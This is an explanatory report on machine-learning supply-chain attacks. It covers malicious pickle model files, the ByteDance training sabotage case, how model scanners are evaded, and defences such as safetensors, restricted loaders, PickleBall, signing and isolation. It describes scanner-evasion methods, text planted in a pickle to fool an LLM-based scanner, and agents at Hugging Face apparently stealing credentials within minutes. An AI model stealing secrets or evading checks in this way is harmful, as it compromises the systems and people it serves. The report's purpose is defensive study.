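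Injected code can also corrupt a model's answers after training. Sleepy Pickle could do this by replacing one of the model's functions in memory. Suppose such code removes the allergies from one summary in 500 at the hospital. The hospital summarises 1,000 notes a day, so two summaries would be bad. If staff compare 5% of summaries with the original notes, they would find a bad one every ten days on average, by which time there would be about 20. Even then, they might take it for an ordinary mistake, since language models sometimes leave things out.

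### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. After rumours spread that October, it confirmed that it had dismissed him for "maliciously interfering" with a training task, according to the South China Morning Post. In an internal notice in November, quoted by Huxiu, ByteDance said the interference took place in June and July. It said the intern was unhappy with how his team shared its resources, and had written and altered code to attack the training of its research projects. The attacker was an insider with a valid account.

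ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), and also sought a public apology. The court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract, and rejected the larger claim and the request for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by mid-October 2026.

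Fortune (2024) describes early social media posts alleging that the intern had injected code into a group of graphics processors and caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance said claims of that much damage, and of more than 8,000 affected processors, were seriously exaggerated, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The company sued for about a ninth of that amount, which makes the $10 million figure hard to believe.

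In October 2026, the intern said on a podcast that another intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs, so he used a program written by GPT to stall or stop that intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He admitted that this was wrong but denied touching anyone else's work or "poisoning" any model.

Within a day, a long statement appeared under the names of five former colleagues, who described something much closer to silent corruption. They said it began in March 2024, when a small project called LlamaGen kept failing because someone had added random noise to the weights of a text model it used. The failures stopped when a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the model, and nobody suspected sabotage.

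According to the statement, the intern then altered PyTorch on the cluster that was training Goku, a video model. The alterations doubled the corrections while the logs looked normal. They also used the current time to shuffle the training data, so no run could be repeated exactly, and very occasionally made a process stop communicating with the others.

A rare fault of that sort is very hard to find. Suppose each process communicates once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of the fault each time. With 1,000 processes, the fault would appear about every 17 minutes. An engineer trying to reproduce it on eight processes would wait about 35 hours on average.

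The former colleagues say that Goku's runs at first broke down every day or two, and later couldn't last three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock to find the cause, while the intern attended their meetings. On 30 July someone found altered code on one machine by chance. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had logged in.

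Both sides agree that the intern used code to interfere with training. The colleagues' statement is the main evidence on whether he only stopped jobs or also corrupted them. It is detailed and signed by name, but outsiders can't check it against ByteDance's records. The court's decision, as reported, doesn't settle the question. The intern had not answered the statement by mid-October.

### What late discovery costs

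Suppose a company trains a model on 1,024 processors that cost $2 an hour each, or $2,048 an hour in total, and saves a checkpoint every two hours. A crash can happen at any time between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys one hour of work, worth $2,048.

If injected code corrupts the training and nobody notices for ten days, the company loses all 240 hours of training, or $491,520. The table also covers a miner that takes 5% of the cluster's capacity for ten days, and ransomware that destroys every copy of a model after 30 days of training.

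| Failure | Hours of work lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | $2,048 |
| Mining | 12 | $24,576 |
| Silent corruption | 240 | $491,520 |
| Destruction of every copy | 720 | $1,474,560 |

These figures cover only the processors, not salaries, restarts or the cost of the delay to the business. Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical company's fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000, including engineers' time. Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, so it has some interest in a high estimate, but the range doesn't look unreasonable compared with the processor costs.

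Frequent crashes can also become expensive. The Goku team reportedly had a crash roughly every two and a half hours. A run that crashes at random at that average rate, and still saves only every two hours, wastes about a third of its computing time, which on this cluster would be worth around $17,000 a day.

### Why recovery needs a clean checkpoint

After a crash, the company can resume from the latest checkpoint. But after ten days of corruption, the last 120 checkpoints are all corrupted, and the company has to find out when the corruption began so that it can go back to an earlier one. If investigators can only narrow the start down to a particular week, the company has to use a checkpoint from before that week and lose the good work done between that checkpoint and the start of the corruption.

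There may be no checkpoint left from before the corruption, because checkpoints take up a lot of space. Storing 120 copies of the hospital's 16 GB model would take nearly 2 terabytes, not counting other training state. A team that keeps only the last three days would have 36 checkpoints, all corrupted, and would have to restart training from the beginning.

It is also hard to tell whether a checkpoint is clean. A hash doesn't help if the program that saved the file was corrupted. A better test is to repeat part of the training on a freshly installed machine and compare the results. This works only if the data comes in the same order both times, so the random seed for shuffling can't be taken from the clock.

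The company also needs clean software to recover. If the attacker's changes are still in the cluster's copy of PyTorch, they will start corrupting the model as soon as training resumes, even from a good checkpoint. A checkpoint in pickle format could also reintroduce the attacker's code when the company loads it.

### Robots and critical services

No account of the incidents described so far mentions a physical injury. The LeRobot flaw would have let an attacker run code on a robot's computer, and the attacker would have needed to do little more to change how the robot moves. Whether that would hurt anyone depends on the robot's strength, who is standing near it, and whether it has limits that software can't override.

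There is also little evidence about critical services. CISA's listing of the MONAI Label flaw means attackers have used it, but doesn't show whether a hospital lost its scans or treated a patient wrongly. Hospitals and factories have reasons not to disclose such incidents, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

At the hospital, an outage would probably be the safer failure. If the summariser went down, staff would have to read the full notes, which is slow but is how they worked before. If it left out an allergy but otherwise worked normally, a doctor might have no reason to open the notes.

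## How common are malicious models, and do scanners catch them?

Before loading a downloaded model, the hospital's data scientists could check it with a model scanner, a tool that inspects model files for dangerous content without loading them. Hugging Face runs several scanners on every upload. These scanners recognise known attacks well but are much worse at recognising new ones. Malicious models seem to be rare, so most of the alarms are false.

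### Risky formats, custom code and actual attacks

Reports about dangerous models often don't distinguish between models that could carry code, models that need custom code to load, and models in which someone has found an attack.

Pickle is the main format that can carry code. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories less than about a year old with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Pickle was far more common when *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nearly the whole site in July 2024. Over 55% of the models it counted used a pickle-based format, such as PyTorch's usual one.

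These figures don't show how fast pickle is disappearing, because one covers popular new repositories and the other covers everything. File counts also differ from repository counts, since the 929 repositories contained 9,544 pickle files, about ten each. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face in two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files.

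Custom code is less common. Siddiq and colleagues found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%), 3.20% of 192,556 on OpenCSG, and 4.65% of 68,736 on ModelScope. All 42 repositories in two small collections, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, relied on it. Adding up the platforms probably counts some models twice, because OpenCSG introduced a feature in 2024 for copying repositories from other sites.

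Known attacks are much rarer. Zhao's team ran its own detection tool, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face. The tool found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800, though some were harmless demonstrations by researchers. It also found nine malicious loading scripts among 176,386 datasets.

| What the count covers | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular new repositories with a pickle file (Qin and colleagues) | 929 | 10,023 | 9.3% |
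| Hugging Face repositories with custom code (Siddiq and colleagues) | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.74% |
| Models found to be malicious in 2024 (Zhao and colleagues) | 91 | 705,991 | 0.013% |

Also in 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported roughly 100 models with harmful code. Both teams found models from the same account, so the two counts overlap, and adding them would count some models twice.

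JFrog notes that most code that looks malicious comes from researchers and bug hunters, who might make a model open the calculator to prove that it can run a program. One more worrying model opened a connection that would let a stranger control the machine. The address at the other end belonged to a South Korean research network, so this too may have been an experiment. JFrog let the model connect from a decoy machine full of fake secrets, but nobody sent a command before the connection closed a day later. Another model with a similar purpose may have had real victims. Several users complained about it, and Hugging Face blocked it.

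### Weaknesses in custom code

Siddiq and colleagues also checked the custom code. They found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run while a model loads. They scanned these files with three static analysers, which search source code for risky patterns without running it, and with YARA, which compares files with signatures such as those of known malware. The table shows the share of repositories in which each tool found something.

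| Tool | Hugging Face | OpenCSG | ModelScope | Most common finding on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 7.70% | 31.92% | 6.73% | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 4.60% | 4.54% | 15.94% | NumPy used inside PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | 5.16% | 0.50% | 5.04% | Comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret (98%) |
| YARA | 6.98% | 0.39% | 6.26% | The signature of a 3D graphics format (83%) |

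Most of these findings are harmless. An `assert` statement stops a program if a condition is false, which is a normal way to catch mistakes. Bandit also reported about 10,000 possible passwords in Hugging Face code. Many are probably false alarms, because Bandit looks for variable names that contain words such as "token", and in a language model a token is usually a piece of text. Most of YARA's remaining matches involved virtual machines, and the study treats none of the matches as clear evidence of malware.

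Semgrep's more serious findings on Hugging Face included 494 uses of `eval` and many uses of pickle. But even a serious weakness is not an attack, and `eval` does no harm if it receives only text that the programmer wrote.

A malicious publisher doesn't need a weakness of this kind. Once a user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, the publisher's code can read a private file and upload it using functions that legitimate programs also use, so all three analysers might pass it. The study is therefore better evidence of careless programming than of how many models are dangerous.

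The researchers also tried PickleScan, ModelScan and other scanners of the kind that Hugging Face uses, which reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. That is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these scanners mainly inspect serialized model files. If the hospital scanned only a model's weights, it could easily miss a malicious script in the same repository.

### How scanners decide

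A scanner typically checks a pickle by reading the pickle's instructions without running them and noting which functions they would import. It then needs a rule for deciding which functions are suspicious.

ModelScan checks models against a list of forbidden functions, such as `exec`. It rarely flags harmless models, but it misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list. Many libraries contain functions that call `eval` or `exec` internally, and an attacker can use one of those instead.

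Fickling, from Trail of Bits, flags any function that isn't on its list of allowed functions. It is hard to evade, but it also flags nearly every ordinary model, because machine learning libraries contain thousands of legitimate functions and keep adding new ones.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines both lists. It marks a file as unsafe if it finds a forbidden function and advises caution if it finds an unknown one. The user then has to decide what to do.

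All of these tools judge a function mainly by its name, which often isn't enough. Python's `getattr` fetches a part of an object by name:

```python
shout = getattr("hello", "upper")
print(shout())
```

This code fetches the function that converts text to capitals, then prints HELLO. Legitimate models use `getattr` to rebuild their parts, but an attacker could use it to fetch something dangerous. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of it in models and identified none as malicious.

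Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the 9,544 pickle files in Qin's survey as unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a model that detects objects in images, and used `getattr` for ordinary purposes. Another 2,998 files, nearly a third, had a caution label. Liu and colleagues expect people who see so many needless warnings to stop reading them.

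Even careful users may not understand what they are agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 online discussions about running code from models. Some developers thought that `trust_remote_code` only let the library read a model's description, and some confused it with choosing a version. Others understood the risk well and edited model files by hand to avoid it.

As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five platforms with documented automatic scanning of uploads. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions themselves.

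Other scanners, such as ModelTracer, run the model in isolation and record the system calls it makes. They can detect an attack whatever the function is named, but they need their own list of suspicious calls and can miss code that delays its attack or stops when it detects a test machine.

### Two models that had no warning

In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but were not labeled unsafe. It named the technique nullifAI. The files used an unusual kind of compression, which is probably why PickleScan did not detect them.

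The pickles inside were also damaged. PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before it searched for dangerous functions, so it could miss code in a damaged pickle even though Python would still run that code.

The code would have given someone remote control of the machine. But PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open the compressed files either, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a real campaign. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to find threats in damaged files.

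### How researchers evaded the scanners

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues published a much more systematic test. They tried to get malicious pickles past PickleScan, Hugging Face's version of it, ModelScan, and an online scanner from the security company Protect AI.

| What the researchers varied | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The route by which a framework unpacks and loads the file | 22 | 19 evaded all four scanners |
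| Irregularities that make a scanner stop with an error | 9 | 7 evaded all four scanners |
| The function that the pickle uses | 133 | 89% evaded the best scanner, and nearly all evaded the others |

The loading routes used a well-known dangerous function, so any scanner that reached the pickle should have recognised it. The scanners missed it because they didn't unpack files in all the ways the frameworks do. The errors are a separate problem, because if a scanner stops halfway and reports no threat, the user may think the file is safe. This should be easier to fix, since a scanner could treat every file it can't read as suspicious.

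The 133 functions are the hardest problem. Only 68 of them can run arbitrary code, and most of the others read or write files, but the researchers found them all in Python's standard library and just three common packages. A program searched for candidates, and a language model wrote test attacks. Of the 108 attacks that passed an automatic check, 104 worked. If such functions are this easy to find, nobody can expect a list of forbidden ones to be complete.

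Protect AI updated its scanner after the report, and the Keras developers closed one loading route. NVIDIA closed one route in NeMo but postponed a decision on another for a year because closing it would have made the software unusable. The free scanners were slow to improve. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested 57 attacks based on these functions, of which PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none.

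Pradhan's team published its own attacks in July 2026. The dangerous part of each attack is outside the model file, in a package the victim has to install or an extra file they have to download. The team added these attacks to 3,000 models and compared the results with 3,000 harmless models. They also tested 85 malicious models from the collection Zhao's team had published.

| Tool | New attacks caught (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) | Older attacks caught (of 85) |
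|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 | 85 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 2,039 | 54 | 85 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 | 63 |

The zeros are less alarming than they look because these attacks require a lot from the victim. In one version, the victim has to install a malicious package that replaces a component on the scanners' lists of allowed functions. The weights-only loader caught only 39 of 1,000 such models, but the malicious package could have run its code without a model.

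The other two versions use an ordinary package or a file supplied with the model, and the victim also has to turn off PyTorch's default protection. This is plausible because some legitimate models require it too. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan did mark both as suspicious.

The high scores on the older attacks are also less impressive than they look. MalHug, the tool that found these attacks, was partly built from Fickling and ModelScan, which picked out suspicious models for it to examine. An attack that neither scanner could recognise was unlikely to get into the collection.

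### Can better scanners reduce the errors?

Ohayon and colleagues replaced the lists with a classifier that learns from examples. Their tool, SafePickle, calculates how often each type of instruction occurs in a pickle and compares the result with patterns from known files. It ignores function names, so an attacker can't evade it just by choosing an unfamiliar function.

The researchers labelled 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, then trained the classifier on some and tested it on the rest. The best version caught 87.5% of the malicious files and cleared 96.9% of the harmless ones. The study reports an F1 score of 90%, which combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct. However, those detection rates imply an F1 score of about 82% for malicious files. The 90% figure seems to average in the score for harmless files, and the study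 didn't do this for the other scanners.

SafePickle did worse on files from another research group. It caught 93% of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms were false. PickleScan caught 97% and cleared 93% of the same files. A classifier trained on one collection can easily misclassify unfamiliar kinds of harmless files as attacks. But SafePickle detected all nine repackaged attacks that its developers rebuilt from Liu's study.

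DITTO, published by Qin and colleagues in October 2026, examines what a pickle does with each function. It finds the pickle using the framework's own loading code, which avoids missed routes. It then imitates the pickle interpreter without calling dangerous functions, records the steps, removes the routine ones, and gives the rest to a language model to assess. If a pickle uses `getattr` to fetch part of an object detector, the language model can classify that as normal.

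In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in each of three runs and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. On the same files, PickleScan caught every attack it managed to scan but wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless files. DITTO took about four seconds per file and PickleScan about 0.2 seconds, but the extra time seems worthwhile for so few false alarms.

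The result depends on the language model, though. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 attacks when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the original model, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The missed attacks were obvious demonstrations that did no real damage, so the misses may partly reflect a different definition of malicious. In 7 of the 20 false alarms across the three runs, the original model labeled the file malicious even though its reasoning described the file as harmless.

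An attacker could also put text in a pickle file to make the language model classify the file as safe. The researchers tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO still recognised the attack, but that is very little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can keep trying.

### Why false alarm rates vary so much

The same scanner can score very well or very poorly depending on which harmless files the researchers choose for the test. The table shows PickleScan's results in the three 2026 studies.

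| Harmless files in the test | Number | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Popular models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged (Pradhan and colleagues) | 3,000 | 0% |
| Files from another research group (Ohayon and colleagues) | 255 | 7% |
| Mostly files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result (Qin and colleagues) | 959 | 29% |
| Hugging Face files that the researchers labelled themselves (Ohayon and colleagues) | 648 | 100% |

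The studies used different versions of PickleScan, but that can hardly explain the whole range of results. Pradhan's team chose models that Hugging Face's scanners, including PickleScan, had already passed, so the 0% result was almost guaranteed. Qin's team included many files that are difficult for scanners, which made the test harder than everyday use.

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Zhao's survey found 76 malicious models among about 363,000 in pickle-based formats, or about one in 4,800. At that rate, a million pickle files would include about 210 attacks. If DITTO performed as well as in its test, it would catch them all but flag about 7,000 harmless files, so only about one alarm in 34 would be real. At PickleScan's false positive rate of 28.7%, only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real.

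### From the laboratory to the hospital

Evading a scanner is only one step in an attack. The attacker also has to persuade someone to load the model and get past protections such as PyTorch's weights-only loading, both before Hugging Face removes the file. The laboratory tests don't cover these steps, so an evasion rate of 89% doesn't mean that an attack has an 89% chance of succeeding, or that 89% of real attacks go unnoticed.

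Real attackers may also have had little need for new methods. Most of the malicious models in Zhao's collection used functions that any scanner would recognise. Attackers may rarely try to evade scanners, or the tools may have missed those who did. The nullifAI models did get past Hugging Face's scanner, so at least a few attacks went undetected, although even those looked like tests.

Hand inspection is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a scanner's list. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files labelled unsafe and another 685 for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result, and found that none of the 706 was malicious. This is mildly reassuring for popular models, since an attack that made a scanner crash could have ended up among those 685. But nobody inspected the 5,840 files labelled safe, which would include any attack that had fooled the scanner.

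A sample of 706 is also too small to rule out a fairly high rate. If one file in 235 were malicious, which is more than 30 times the rate in Zhao's survey, a random sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. Pradhan and colleagues mention that ModelTracer's developers found 14 malicious models among 12,793, or about one in 900, which is also higher than Zhao's rate.

Surveys also miss models that disappear before anyone counts them. A survey taken a week after the fake model of November 2026 appeared would not have included it, even if people had loaded it before Hugging Face disabled it.

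If the hospital picked 20 models at random each year, and Zhao's rate still held, it would pick a malicious one about once in 390 years. But nobody picks models at random, and a count of models doesn't show how many people load each one. The most popular pickle file in Qin's survey was published by OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. If an attacker took over that repository for a day, users could download the malicious version about 240,000 times, but a survey would count it as one malicious model.

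The hospital should still scan what it downloads, since a scan takes seconds and would probably catch a copy of an old attack. It would help much less against someone who had prepared carefully. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are all free, so an attacker can test a file on them and keep changing it until it passes, then upload it.

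## Which defences work, and what does each leave open?

The strongest defences give the program that reads a file no way to call a function, so evading a scanner doesn't help an attacker. Others check where files and packages come from, or limit what an attacker's code can do once it runs.

### Files that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. According to the library's documentation, *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a description. The description follows as JSON text and lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the arrays' numbers.

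A very small model might have a table of six weights and a pair of constants, with two bytes for each number. Its description would look like this:

```json
{"weight": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 12]},
"bias": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [2], "data_offsets": [12, 16]}}
```

| Bytes | Contents | What the loader does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | The number 136 | Reads the length of the description |
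| 9 to 144 | The description | Reads the text and checks that the sizes and positions agree |
| 145 to 160 | Eight numbers | Copies them into memory |

The loader never uses a name from the file to look up a Python function. If someone renamed the first array `print`, the loader would return an array called `print`. The greeting pickle from the section on loading models needed an instruction that calls a function, but a safetensors file contains no instructions.

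Other rules make the format harder to abuse. Arrays can't overlap or have unused bytes between them, where someone could hide a second file. The description can't exceed 100 MB, so an attacker can't tie up the loader with an enormous text. According to the documentation, the safetensors library had roughly 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5. A library that small is much easier to check, though it may have grown since.

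In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside audit. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports no critical flaw leading to code execution. The auditors, Trail of Bits (2023), listed ten findings, however. For example, the library didn't check the arrays' positions against the total size of the data. Vague rules about the description also meant that two programs could read the same file differently. The tool that converted PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code. Converting a pickle usually means loading it first, so the hospital should convert files only on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

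Safetensors also doesn't check the values it stores, so a file containing infinities or poisoned weights will still load normally.

### The settings and code around the weights

A model also needs settings, and sometimes its own Python code. In the Hydra flaws, a setting could name a function for another part of the program to call. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues found the same weakness in two formats that their developers promoted as safer than pickle. They discovered six flaws that each let a model run code.

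Three of the flaws were in Keras, whose newer files describe a model's layers in JSON. Keras has a safe mode meant to block dangerous models. The researchers first found that a file could name an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras would call it. The developers then restricted layers mainly to Keras's own code. The researchers got around this with functions inside Keras, including one that switched safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored safe mode without warning when loading models in the older HDF5 format.

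Keras has fixed all three, most recently in version 3.11.3. Google's security team had told the researchers that "models are code" and declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability because it no longer considered safe mode a reliable barrier.

The other three flaws were in Skops, a format for models built with the scikit-learn library. Users have to approve any unfamiliar types in a file before Skops loads them. Two of the flaws let a file show the user a harmless type while Skops used something else. Hugging Face labelled the researchers' malicious files for these two flaws "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

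The reassuring name "safe mode" may increase the risk by making users less cautious. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 practitioners code for loading a shared Keras model and asked how comfortable they would be running it. The average comfort rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about an attacker's code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small and came partly from social media, but the change is large.

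Refusing custom code can also fail, because the setting doesn't always take effect. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) describes two model files in vLLM that turned on `trust_remote_code` for parts of a model even when the user had explicitly turned it off. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in transformers version 5.2.0 that let a repository override the user's choice when loading LightGlue, an image-matching model. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is still worthwhile because it blocks ordinary custom code, but it doesn't protect users when the loading code ignores it.

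### PyTorch's restricted loader

Many models exist only as pickle files. PyTorch's restricted loader can open most of these files without giving them access to all of Python. It appeared in version 1.13 in November 2022 and became the default in version 2.6 in early 2025.

The loader has its own pickle interpreter with a short list of permitted functions, mostly ones that rebuild arrays. With the greeting pickle, it would stop with an error at the instruction `GLOBAL builtins print`, because `print` isn't on the list. The instruction that calls `print` comes later, so nothing would appear on the screen.

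OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw, with a severity of 9.3, that let a file run code despite this loader. It affected versions up to 2.5.1, and PyTorch fixed it in 2.6.0, which also turned the loader on by default. The people at risk were therefore those who had turned the loader on themselves for protection. In OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the person who found the flaw points out that PyTorch's documentation had called the setting safe. According to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, which rebuilt part of the attack, the harm happens after loading, when the model processes an input.

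OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes a later flaw, CVE-2026-24747, with a severity of 8.8. A file could apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to another kind of object, or declare an array of one size and supply data of another. Either could corrupt memory and might then let an attacker run code. The list of permitted functions doesn't block this attack, because the file doesn't need to name a forbidden one. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, so a hospital that stopped upgrading at 2.6 would have both the restricted loader and this flaw.

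### How PickleBall decides what a model needs

PyTorch uses one list of allowed functions for every model, and that list is too short for some libraries. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that builds a separate list for each library from its source code. The tool is based on the idea that a harmless pickle should need only the functions that rebuild the model's own parts.

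PickleBall examines a queue of classes, starting with the finished model's class, until the queue is empty. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, which controls how pickle rebuilds its objects, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue. Otherwise it permits the class itself and queues the class's subclasses and the types of everything its objects contain.

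The hospital's model might belong to a class called `Summariser`, which contains a `Tensor` of weights and a `WordList`. PickleBall would produce these permissions:

| Class | What the source code shows | May import | May call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Summariser` | It contains a `Tensor` and a `WordList` | `Summariser` | |
| `Tensor` | Its `__reduce__` method returns `read_weights` | `read_weights` | `read_weights` |
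| `WordList` | It contains only text | `WordList` | |

When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle interpreter with one that enforces these permissions. If the file refers to anything else, such as `print`, the interpreter supplies a dummy object that causes an error only if the program uses it. Harmless models often contain leftovers from training that are not needed later, and this approach lets them load.

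Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. They counted a harmless model as a success only if it gave the same answer with the restrictions as without them.

| Loader | Harmless models that worked (of 252) | Malicious models stopped (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 157 (62.3%) | 84 |

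PyTorch's loader opened every model from 12 of the libraries and none of the 95 from the other four. PickleBall opened 46 of those 95. But it blocked two speech models that PyTorch's loader accepted, because they tried to load another pickle while running. PickleBall did worst on YOLO, the object detector that also causes problems for scanners. It rejected 36 of 51 models made with a recent version of YOLO, because some of them refer to a component by a different name from the one in the source code.

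*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* repeated the test independently. PickleBall rejected 20.5% of the harmless models and PyTorch's loader rejected 37.8%, and again neither let a malicious one through. The results confirm the earlier measurements, but the test used nearly the same models, so it doesn't show how PickleBall would perform on others.

The perfect score against malicious models also warrants some caution, because nobody had written those models to evade PickleBall. Its lists typically allow a file to call about 61 functions, but the models in the test used 2 to 11. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions into something harmful, as Digregorio and colleagues did with Keras's own code. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall and left the question to later research.

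PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to write a list for each library, and enforcing the list slowed loading by less than 3% on average. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse it, which most hospitals wouldn't want to do.

### Checking where a file came from

Software packages have to contain code, so no format can make them harmless. The hospital can at least make sure it receives the exact package it chose. A version label may not guarantee this, because someone with the right access may be able to attach it to different content, as the attackers did with Trivy's tags.

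A hash depends on a file's content, so changing even one letter changes the hash. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of `hello` begins with 2cf24dba and that of `Hello` begins with 185f8db3. If the hospital records a hash for every package, including the dependencies of its dependencies, pip can reject any file that doesn't match. Each version of a Hugging Face repository has a similar identifier, which data scientists can use to request a specific version instead of the newest one.

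A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the hospital recorded the hash. A file that was already malicious will still match. Staying on one version of a library also preserves its flaws. A hospital that stayed on transformers 5.2.0 would have kept the flaw that let a settings file download and run an attacker's kernels. Hospitals therefore have to update sometimes, and each update could bring in a malicious release.

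Waiting a few days before installing a new release reduces the risk of installing a malicious one. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx releases of March 2026 within hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. That wait would not have been long enough for the fake torchtriton package, which stayed up for about five days.

But waiting also delays urgent fixes, like the one for the Langflow flaw that attackers exploited within a day, so the hospital needs a way to approve security fixes early. Waiting works only if someone else discovers the malware in the meantime, so malware that goes undetected for a month would get through.

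Developers can make hijacked releases less likely by replacing permanent publishing tokens with ones that expire within minutes, so that a stolen token soon becomes useless. Short-lived tokens don't help against an attacker who controls the release process itself, as in LiteLLM's October attack.

A signature shows who approved a file. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate the signature from the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone alters the file in a mirror, a cache or the hospital's shared store, the check fails. The hospital could also sign its own checkpoints, so that a clerk without the key couldn't replace one unnoticed.

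A signature proves only that someone with the key signed those exact bytes, so malicious code can have a valid one. A stranger can create a key and sign a model that steals passwords. If LiteLLM's build system had signed its releases, a user who checked could have spotted the March malware, which never went through that system. The October malware did go through it, so it would have had a genuine signature.

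### Limiting what the code can do

All of these measures can fail, so the hospital should plan for a stranger's code running on one of its machines. It could split the job among three workers. The first downloads files but has no access to patient notes. The second converts and tests the files with no network connection. The third trains on the notes but can't reach the internet. Code in a malicious model might then read the notes, but it couldn't send them over the internet.

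The workers shouldn't hold permanent credentials either. A separate service can give each worker the files it needs and collect the results. The agents would have gained much less from the HDF5 trick at Hugging Face if the worker's environment had contained no secrets. Workers should also process files from strangers in a virtual machine rather than just a container.

According to Elastic, the agents in that intrusion first tried to make the worker request credentials from the cloud provider's internal address. These attempts failed because Hugging Face allowed datasets to refer only to certain web addresses. The agents then turned to local files, which the rule didn't cover.

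A list of permitted addresses that let workers contact Hugging Face would also have let through the agents' commands, which travelled through a public dataset there. Blocking all outside connections is safer for the machine with the patient notes.

The hospital should also require a key for messages between its processes. Malicious code running in one worker can use that worker's key, so the hospital should replace pickle in those messages with a format such as MessagePack.

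After the intrusion, Hugging Face added stricter admission controls to its clusters, which are rules about which containers a cluster will start. The agents had started a container with access to all the files on its host machine, and a rule could block any container with that level of access.

Monitoring can catch some of the attacks that other defences miss. Elastic recommends alerts for a few events that most intrusions have in common: a data worker starting a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a data worker searching for passwords, stolen credentials being used from an unusual place, and a new program contacting an unfamiliar address. The shell alert should rarely be false, because a worker that converts tables has little reason to open a shell.

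It would still have missed the HDF5 trick, which happened inside the worker's normal program and didn't need a shell. The agents had the secrets within three minutes, faster than most people would respond, so an alert is much more useful if it stops the worker automatically. Elastic sells such software. It based its advice on public accounts of the attack and doesn't claim to cover everything the agents tried.

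*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* takes this idea further with a tool called RE-MOAT. Models made with the same framework behave very similarly, so the researchers could list the requests these models normally make to the operating system during loading and inference, with only 27 entries for three frameworks. The tool runs a model in isolation and reports any request not on the list, such as a connection to an outside server while loading a local file.

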